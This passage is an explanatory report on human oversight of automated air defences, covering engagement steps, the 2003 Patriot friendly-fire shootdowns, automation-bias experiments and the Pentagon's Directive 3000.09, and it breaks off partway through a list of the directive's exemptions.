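# Human oversight of AI-driven military defences: fast deployment and the programmes meant to make it reliable

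## How an automated defence decides to fire, and where a person can step in

An air defence system finds aircraft, missiles and drones and shoots them down before they reach whatever it protects. A radar picks up an object, a computer works out where it is going, and a gun or missile launcher fires at the point where projectile and target should meet. Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic system of this kind, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. In *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries and judged that the operating principle had not changed since the Mark 56, though radars and fire control had improved.

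Systems differ in how much of this work they leave to people. Some wait for an operator to approve each shot, while others fire by themselves once a commander has switched them on. Armies have a strong reason to want automatic fire because cheap drones can arrive in groups. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from training examples, is also replacing some of the fixed tests used in older systems. How much control a person has depends on the step at which they intervene and how many seconds are left when they do.

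### The engagement sequence

An engagement is one decision to attack one target, together with the firing that follows. The US Army's air and missile defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), divides the process into six steps: surveil, detect, track and identify, evaluate the threat and assign a weapon, engage, and assess. The US Navy's *MK 15* fact file describes Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun that US warships have carried since 1980, which can work without human help from the search for a target to the check on whether it was destroyed. Its logic is simple and public, so it is a good guide to other automated defences.

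An automated defence first has to detect the threat. Phalanx picks up an incoming missile at about ten nautical miles, according to Bob Stoner's 2009 account for the naval-weapons site NavWeaps. People influence detection beforehand by positioning the radar and choosing the sector it covers. During the attack, they can do little about an object the radar has missed unless someone sees it by other means.

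The computer joins successive radar positions into a track and calculates the object's speed and heading from it. Phalanx then tests whether the object is coming closer, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum. None of these tests depends on who owns the object. The software drops any track that fails. An operator can change the speed limits by hand, and anybody who knows the settings can predict which tracks will pass.

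Classification determines what an object is, such as a cruise missile. The Army treats telling a real threat from a decoy as a separate task, called discrimination. Speed and trajectory help a lot in classifying an anti-ship missile, because little else flies that fast and that low straight at a ship. They help less with a small drone, which can look like a bird on radar, and developers have begun to use machine learning to identify such drones. *The Pentagon wants faster decisions against small drones* (Developments Today, May 2026) describes a US Department of Defense project that uses computer vision to recognise drones faster than an operator could and to separate them from birds. Paratroopers at Fort Bragg have tried the Bumblebee V2, an interceptor drone with automated target recognition, though autonomous identification and interception were still in development, according to the U.S.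 Army's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401, paratroopers test new counter-UAS*. A trained model of this sort produces a label, usually with a score, but no short list of conditions for an operator to inspect. The operator can still look at the target, and the current Phalanx has an infrared camera and control stations for that purpose, according to *Last line of defense* by its manufacturer, RTX.

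Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns the correct reply. The lack of a reply is very little evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since civilian aircraft and friendly ones with broken transponders also fail to reply. SIPRI notes that IFF can positively identify only friends. Phalanx does not use it. Crews of larger systems compensate for these limits by loading the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and marking out zones in which it is safe to fire. A person may add more at this step than at any other, because the sensor data often lacks the decisive fact, such as that an airliner is running late or a damaged jet is returning by the wrong route.

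Next the computer estimates where and when the threat will strike and pairs it with a launcher. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land and uses that to determine whether it merits an interceptor. Pairing becomes a hard scheduling problem when many threats arrive at once. Northrop Grumman announced an AI upgrade for the Army's main counter-drone command system in October 2024, and its spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2024) that the software produces engagement plans in under a quarter of a second, a figure that covers planning alone. An official quoted in Warrior Maven's *Army C-UAS University Accelerates AI for Drone Countermeasure Defenses* describes such tools as decision aids that give the commander time to think. The commander can reorder or reject the plan, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this less likely.

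Phalanx locks on at about five miles and opens fire at about two. It tracks its bullets by radar and corrects its aim. In systems that need approval to fire, an officer with engagement authority gives it, and the U.S. Army wants that authority delegated to the lowest level possible. The chance to veto may end at launch, since some weapons, such as the Stinger missile, guide themselves once fired.

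In the last step, the system assesses whether it has destroyed the target. Phalanx counts a target as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up, then moves to the next target. A person watching can order another shot or stop the gun.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms are the usual shorthand for human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, used them to classify robotic weapons, as did Scharre and Horowitz's *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015).

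With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves each engagement. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, works this way in practice. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to run the whole process alone, but prospective buyers feared mistakes and asked for safeguards. By 2017, according to the company, every user had chosen a mode in which an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to shoot.

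With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Phalanx in its automatic mode is the standard example.

With a human out of the loop, the system fires by itself and nobody can stop it in time. Active protection systems on tanks, such as Israel's Trophy, come close to this. They detect an incoming rocket or missile and destroy it just before it hits. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the shooter is at least 400 metres away, and concludes that this leaves far too little time for a person to authorise or supervise the shot.

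Yet Scharre and Horowitz list the same class of weapon as on the loop, since the crew sits beside it and can turn it off. The disagreement is over what "stop" means, because a tank crew can prevent the next shot but not the current one. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the controller of any supervised defence may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to end the firing afterwards. Human Rights Watch therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is on the loop in name only. By that definition, Phalanx's category depends on the speed of the attack.

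In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, would drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". One of his reasons is that the choice of term depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if the process is only keeping a distance from the car ahead.

The terms don specify what quality of involvement is required, so an operator who approves every target without looking still counts as "in the loop".

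Officials have also changed how they use these terms. DiNapoli quotes the general in charge of North American air defence telling senators in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office told reporters it had no authority to take the human out of the loop. By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could remain in the loop for every autonomous decision. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that US policy doesn't require a human in the loop.

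### Why defence came before attack

In October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. Navies had planned their air defences around manned aircraft, and NavWeaps traces the rush for last-ditch ship defences to that sinking. A small, low-flying missile leaves a crew very little time to react. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes close-in guns as built to respond faster than a person can.

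Defences were automated because they had to react quickly, and simple rules were good enough because of the setting. Sea and air hold fewer objects than land does, and Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (2022) notes that autonomous targeting began mostly at sea and in the air. A defender also knows that its target is coming closer, while an attacking weapon has to pick out a tank from trucks, trees and houses. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017), summarising the SIPRI study, reported that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in clutter and bad weather. Israel's Harpy was one of the exceptions among attacking weapons. It circles over an area and dives on enemy radars, which it can identify by their emissions.

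Mistakes also tend to do less harm in open water (Defense One, 2025). The land version of Phalanx fires only at airborne projectiles, while the ship version can also engage fast boats, a difference that SIPRI attributes mainly to the higher risk of collateral damage on land. The land version's shells destroy themselves in flight so that live rounds do not fall on friendly troops. Counter-drone defence on land lacks many of the conditions that made the early systems manageable, because the targets are slow and resemble birds and friendly drones, and people live underneath.

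### A time budget

The round numbers below are illustrative and describe no particular weapon. A missile flying at 300 metres per second will arrive about 83 seconds after the radar detects it at 25 kilometres. That speed is realistic. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives a speed of around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres per second, for cruise missiles of the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen.

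The distance is also realistic for a low-flying missile, because the Earth's curvature hides it from a ship's radar until it crosses the radar horizon. Kauderer discusses this limit for cruise missiles over land. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√a + √t), where a and t are the heights of the antenna and target in metres. For an antenna 15 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, it is about 25 kilometres.

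Twenty drones flying at 50 metres per second and detected at 2 kilometres would arrive together 40 seconds later. If one person must approve every shot, that leaves 2 seconds per drone. The person has less time than this to decide, because the system needs time to form and identify a track, and the interceptor needs time to reach the drones while they are still some way out.

| | One missile | Twenty drones |
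|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 83 s | 40 s |
| Less the flight inside the safety distance (5 km; 500 m) | 17 s | 10 s |
| Less the interceptor's flight to that distance | 8 s | 3 s |
| Less tracking and identification | 10 s | 5 s |
| Left for human decisions | 48 s | 22 s, or 1.1 s per drone |

A crew with 48 seconds to decide can look at a screen and ask a colleague, but it has less time if it wants to allow for a second shot if the first misses. In the method the U.S. Army calls shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires, checks the result and fires again if necessary. If the check takes five seconds and the interceptor averages 600 metres per second, the first launch must come within 38 seconds of detection, which leaves 28 seconds to decide. When there is too little time for this method, the manual's alternative is a salvo of two shots fired almost at once.

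For the drones, faster planning software helps only a little, because approval takes up most of the remaining time. Detecting them at 4 kilometres would help more, raising the time available to about 3 seconds per drone. The operator could also approve all twenty as a group and have the full 22 seconds for one decision, but would no longer check each target and so would probably miss a friendly drone among them.

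Real engagements can happen at much closer range. On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile within a nautical mile of the ship, as Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reported. At the speed Tollast gives, a missile at that distance is about six seconds from impact. Earlier interceptions in the area had been at eight miles or more, according to an account cited in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. The official who confirmed the incident declined to explain why the ship had used its last line of defence.

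### Four ways in which a defence can be good or bad

Claims that a defence "works" conflate properties that need separate evidence. Average accuracy, the share of test cases a system gets right, can mislead even when the test is fair. Suppose a classifier is right 99 times in 100, and a base's radar records a thousand birds and friendly aircraft for every hostile drone. The classifier will raise about ten false alarms for each real attack.

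Reliability under changed conditions means that a defence still works when the weather, terrain or type of drone differs from the test. CEPA, a policy institute, says existing automatic defences are largely predictable because their users typically restrict them to specific targets in uncluttered surroundings. Their predictability in those conditions is weak evidence of how the same degree of automation would perform over a town.

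Making a system robust against an opponent is harder still, because an enemy looks for the one condition in which the system fails and then creates it. A system that performs well on average can still fail this way. SIPRI noted that drone swarms would have to cope with decoys, false signals and cyberattacks before armies could rely on them. Decoys from friendly forces can also cause failures. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material. The Phalanx on the nearby USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit the Missouri without hurting anyone.

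How well a person supervises an automated defence depends on whether they have the time, information and training to correct it, and even a good machine does not guarantee good supervision. The frigate USS Stark had its Phalanx on standby in 1987 when Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. NavWeaps reports that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer gave the order too early. The worst case came on 3 July 1988, when Aegis, the combat system of larger US warships, correctly showed the crew of USS Vincennes an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The officers, under stress and expecting an attack, took it for a fighter descending towards them and shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

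## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns. Unlike the officers of the Vincennes, who had misread largely correct data, the Patriot crews were given wrong data and believed them, as the Army had trained them to do.

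Patriot is a ground-based system that can shoot down aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, took part in early studies that concluded the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Patriot works in lower and more crowded air than Safeguard did, and its software was too "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in every step.

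### A Tornado classified as a missile

In 2003 the Patriot batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions, but they had no orders to defend against aircraft.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. At 2:48 a.m. local time it had just begun its descent towards Ali Al Salem air base and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles detected it. Its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and the navigator. The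 Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, states that the crew complied with their rules of engagement.

Two identification checks failed. The first, Mode 4, is an encrypted exchange. The battery's equipment for it was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's equipment before engine start and found it in order, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The second check, Mode 1, is a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery had not loaded the codes for it, which the inquiry counted as a contributory factor. Loading them might not have saved the Tornado, though, since a transponder without power would presumably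 not have responded in Mode 1 either.

The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain the missing codes, and that a crew with a wider view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

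The classification criteria were very broad because their designers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry wanted much tighter criteria, based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew's training was also too generic, gave little attention to false alarms, and taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Had the crew waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But waiting is a lot to ask of people who believe a missile is about to hit them, and nothing on their screen gave them a reason to wait.

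It is hard to say how much of this was a human decision. According to the British summary, the crew made the decision and launched the missile, while the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". Both descriptions are consistent with a crew that could refuse to fire but had no information on which to base that choice.

### The order that launched a missile by accident

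After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any shot. They had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. The system could still track and classify targets, but it could not fire until a launcher was returned to ready.

On 2 April a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement, and either did not know or forgot that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target. With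 no missile to find, it locked on to the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit the jet and that White died instantly.

The Defense Science Board says the second aircraft was itself classified as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, the track belonged to no aircraft at all. If Hawley is right, even a perfect transponder on the F/A-18 would not have cleared the track and prevented the shot.

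The standby rule required a human decision before every launch, which in theory made the system safer. But under the rule, the switch that the director thought would only ready the system also made it fire in automatic mode. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight.

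The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Each shot now required specific permission from the Air Force, and ballistic missile attacks often leave too little time to get it. Hawley believes this removed Patriot from the fighting, and that the coalition was lucky Iraq launched no more missiles that needed to be intercepted.

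### The arithmetic of rare errors

Patriot did well as a missile defence. It engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, and the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. The trouble was with coalition aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

With some 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". As a crude estimate, if every unit observed each of the 41,000 flights once, there would be 41,000 × 60 = 2.46 million observations. A real battery covers only part of the sky, but it may check the same aircraft several times.

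If each observation has a chance *p* of being misclassified, *N* observations produce *N × p* misclassifications on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, or roughly 1 − e^(−*Np*). The error rates below are illustrative, not measured.

| Error rate per observation | Expected errors in 2.46 million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 24.6 | almost 100% |
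| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.02 | 2% |

A classifier that errs once in a million observations would still have been expected to label two or three friendly aircraft as missiles over this war. With nine real missiles also triggering alarms, roughly one alarm in five would have been false. A crew trained to trust every alarm would then have shot at a friendly aircraft in about one of every five engagements. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements for the war. The two figures are close partly by luck, since one in a million is a round number.

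A tester needs about three million observations without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. That is more than the estimated total for the whole war.

The model is too simple in one respect, because errors with a common cause are not independent. A Tornado with a dead transponder will fail to reply to every battery it passes. Missing replies must also have been fairly common, since the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board said it was puzzled that nobody had ever pushed through a proper fix. It was rare for a missing reply to coincide with a missile-like descent towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters, but with enough flights that combination became likely too.

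### What the Army had taught its crews

The Board wanted a reliable Mode 4, better links between air defences, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted operators to have more control. It argued that largely automatic operation and trust in the software made sense against heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft.

Hawley doubts that putting more responsibility on operators is enough. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. Twelve years later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. In the meantime, the Army had used less experienced crews and trained them less, believing that an automated system needs less skill.

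Hawley argues that automated systems often require more operator training. An operator who controls a system by hand knows what it is doing, but one who only monitors it loses track and has to work out what is happening when something goes wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators need to know how the software reaches its classifications and when to doubt them, but Patriot training relied too heavily on drills with known answers. The rule at the time required such systems to remain under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and Hawley saw developers and users treat a "warm body" at the console as enough. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

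The Army added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But by 2017 training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

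The Army ignored Hawley's advice, and readers should keep that in mind when weighing his account. Its main points agree with the two official inquiries, however, and he doesn't oppose automation as such. He thinks it is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and he warns that operators who interfere too much during such an attack could be overwhelmed.

### The Vincennes as the opposite case

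Leaving the decision to a person, as the Patriot cases might suggest, can also fail. On the Vincennes, people made the decision, and they went against what Aegis was showing them. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. The paper also claims that Aegis had identified the plane as an airliner, but the contrast with the Patriot cases holds on the weaker claim that the altitude and transponder data were right.

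The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 is the strongest evidence against the view that a person in the loop is a safeguard in itself. Several trained officers were involved in the decision to fire, and they made the error that killed the people on board. An automatic mode might not have spared them either, because firing rules like those of Phalanx rely on speed and heading, so correct altitude data would make no difference.

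Blaming human error for the Vincennes shootdown and machine error for those in Iraq may also be too simple. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses both as cases for a theory that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to its accidents. Another of his cases is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with a tanker in 2017. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but its own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators who knew older equipment. Hawley, writing about Patriot, similarly complains that most serious evaluation happens when a system is nearly complete, and by then there is rarely money or time to redesign what the operator sees and does.

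### Experiments on trust in the machine

The shootdowns were few, and each had many causes. Experiments can vary one factor at a time, but in conditions much milder than combat.

The largest study close to this subject comes from Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. Participants practised five times with feedback and then judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

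Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. On this reading, a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the AI. Harder pictures increased switching by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested increased it by just under two.

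However, changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than a coin toss, and someone who is guessing does well to take advice from an extensively tested system.

The more recent study by Kahn and colleagues is more relevant because it separates good advice from bad and its participants were future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice by looking carefully at the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of cases and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task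 and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians.

The cadets also rightly gave weight to testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been well tested, and whether it was a human or an AI made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of rounds, and infer that people distrust algorithms more often than they trust them too much. This finding is less secure, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, and keeping that answer doesn't show distrust. The civilians played 7,020 rounds, of which half were easy and 45% came with AI advice. About 1,580 rounds should therefore have been easy ones with AI advice, which is close to the 1,592 that the analysis counts. The figures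 for automation bias don't have this problem, because they include only rounds in which a participant changed a right answer to a wrong one.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to an air defence crew. The cadets were earning a few bonus marks and were not under attack. The design could not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. It also cannot show that West Point's teaching caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

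Two points in the study by Kahn and colleagues apply directly to Patriot. The first, from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, is that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, so operators are least prepared to catch rare failures. The second is that an organisation can instruct its people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. When that happens, as it did with the Patriot crews, the fault lies with the procedure, and choosing less gullible operators will not fix it.

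### Friendly fire since 2024

Shortly after the carrier USS Harry S. Truman reached the Red Sea in December 2024, its escort, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at American F/A-18s that were coming in to land. The first hit a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, who had attacked the carrier group that night.

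Many of the failures resembled those found by the inquiries of 2003. The cruiser's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly on the voyage, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that people on the Gettysburg thought all friendly aircraft had landed and had the two jets marked as "unknown". Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio. The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, although both missiles had left the ship within about a minute.

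As far as the published findings show, this was a human decision made with faulty automated identification. The Navy's investigators attributed the shot to the ship's commanding officer and judged it wrong on the information available to him. A Navy statement carried by Janes blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group. Officers who briefed reporters said they had found that the IFF problem was in the software and affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. More than 20 years after the Tornado was shot down, a crew again treated the apparent lack of an IFF reply from a friendly aircraft as a sign that it was hostile, but this time the fault was in the ship's own system.

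The losses in the 2026 war with Iran are weaker evidence about automated defences than the first announcements suggested. On 2 March three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests ground-based missile batteries. But *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible, which would mean that a pilot fired. On 4 December another American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Toropin (2026), *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. The F-16's pilot ejected safely, and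 the military is still investigating. It is not publicly known whether automated identification misled the attacking side in either case.

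## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It governs how the armed services design, test and use them, and which ones need approval from senior officials. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), came out nine years after the Patriot shootdowns. According to Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), it made the United States the first country with an official policy on such weapons. The department amended the directive in May 2017 and replaced it in January 2023 with a longer text, also titled *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

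In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported the order on 8 June, which would put the deadline in early September. The government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article from China's state news agency Xinhua relaying reporting by The Washington Post.

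### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...". A weapon with an override is still autonomous if it can fire without the operator doing anything. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and time the shot. If it fires a missile, the missile may guide itself after launch.

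An operator may also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. Someone who approves twenty incoming drones as a single batch is therefore probably still using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if they haven't looked at any one of them.

These definitions don't depend on whether a weapon uses artificial intelligence. Phalanx follows fixed rules about speed and heading, but it counts as autonomous in its automatic mode. A weapon that uses a neural network to spot drones on video is semi-autonomous if a soldier must approve each target. Roughly, a weapon is semi-autonomous if a human is in the loop, and autonomous if the human is on the loop or out of it.

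### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Both versions of the directive require weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. US policy does not require a human in the loop to approve each engagement, though many people read the standard that way. The standard applies to autonomous weapons, which by definition can fire without an operator's approval. The directive also does not ban any class of autonomous weapon, even those that would attack people.

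The directive's wording includes "commanders", so an officer who decides to switch on an automatic mode for an hour over one sector of sky has exercised judgment over the use of force before any target has appeared. It is hard to tell from the text whether that is enough judgment, because the glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment".

The directive is more concrete about design. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show clearly what the system will do and what the operator has to do. Operators also need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

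These conditions would have helped more in the 2003 shootdown of the F/A-18 than in that of the Tornado. The rule on controls addresses the kind of confusion that led to the loss of the F/A-18, when the director did not realise that ready launchers would fire by themselves. Feedback on the system's status would not have shown the crew that fired on the Tornado that the missile on their screen was really an aircraft.

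### Testing without a pass mark

The directive requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and weaknesses to cyberattack. If a weapon contains AI, they must also check that the AI meets the robustness requirements in its own design, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. The service that owns the weapon must then watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

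The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but contains no such thresholds. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, a standard that could still allow many errors. Ten thousand observations without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the 2.46 million Patriot observations estimated for the 2003 war could have produced more than 700 misclassifications.

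The 2012 version was stricter on paper. It required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, and new tests of critical safety features after any later change to the software. The 2023 version replaces "ensure" with "sufficient confidence", which is more realistic, because no test can guarantee performance in war. It also leaves the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees trials under combat conditions, to direct much of the testing after a weapon's first operational trials. How much testing a changed weapon gets may therefore depend on how active that office is.

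### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the exemptions needs senior approval twice. The first comes before formal development, which for most programmes begins once the preliminary design is complete. Three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-highest officer. They check the plans and the design, including how the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and require a preliminary legal review.

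The second approval comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research. By then, tests must have shown how the weapon performs in realistic conditions and that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. Training and a way to monitor the weapon in use must be in place, and a legal review must be complete. Sending a prototype on operations counts as fielding, so a service cannot avoid this approval by calling a weapon a prototype.

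A new version of an approved weapon goes through both reviews again if its algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. This may do little harm with older software, because changes are fairly rare and engineers can list them. But a model that learns from data can behave differently after each retraining, so someone has to decide when it has changed enough to need new reviews.

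The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four officials involved may request a waiver. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, but the testing rules and the standard of human judgment still apply. The 2012 version did not allow the deputy secretary to waive the legal review. The 2023 version drops that restriction, but the services still have a separate duty to review the legality of their weapons.

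Very little is public about how the process has worked. In a 2019 report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told civil society groups that he could not comment on individual weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the services have avoided building weapons that needed the review, fitted them into the exemptions, or obtained approvals in secret.

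### The exemptions

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
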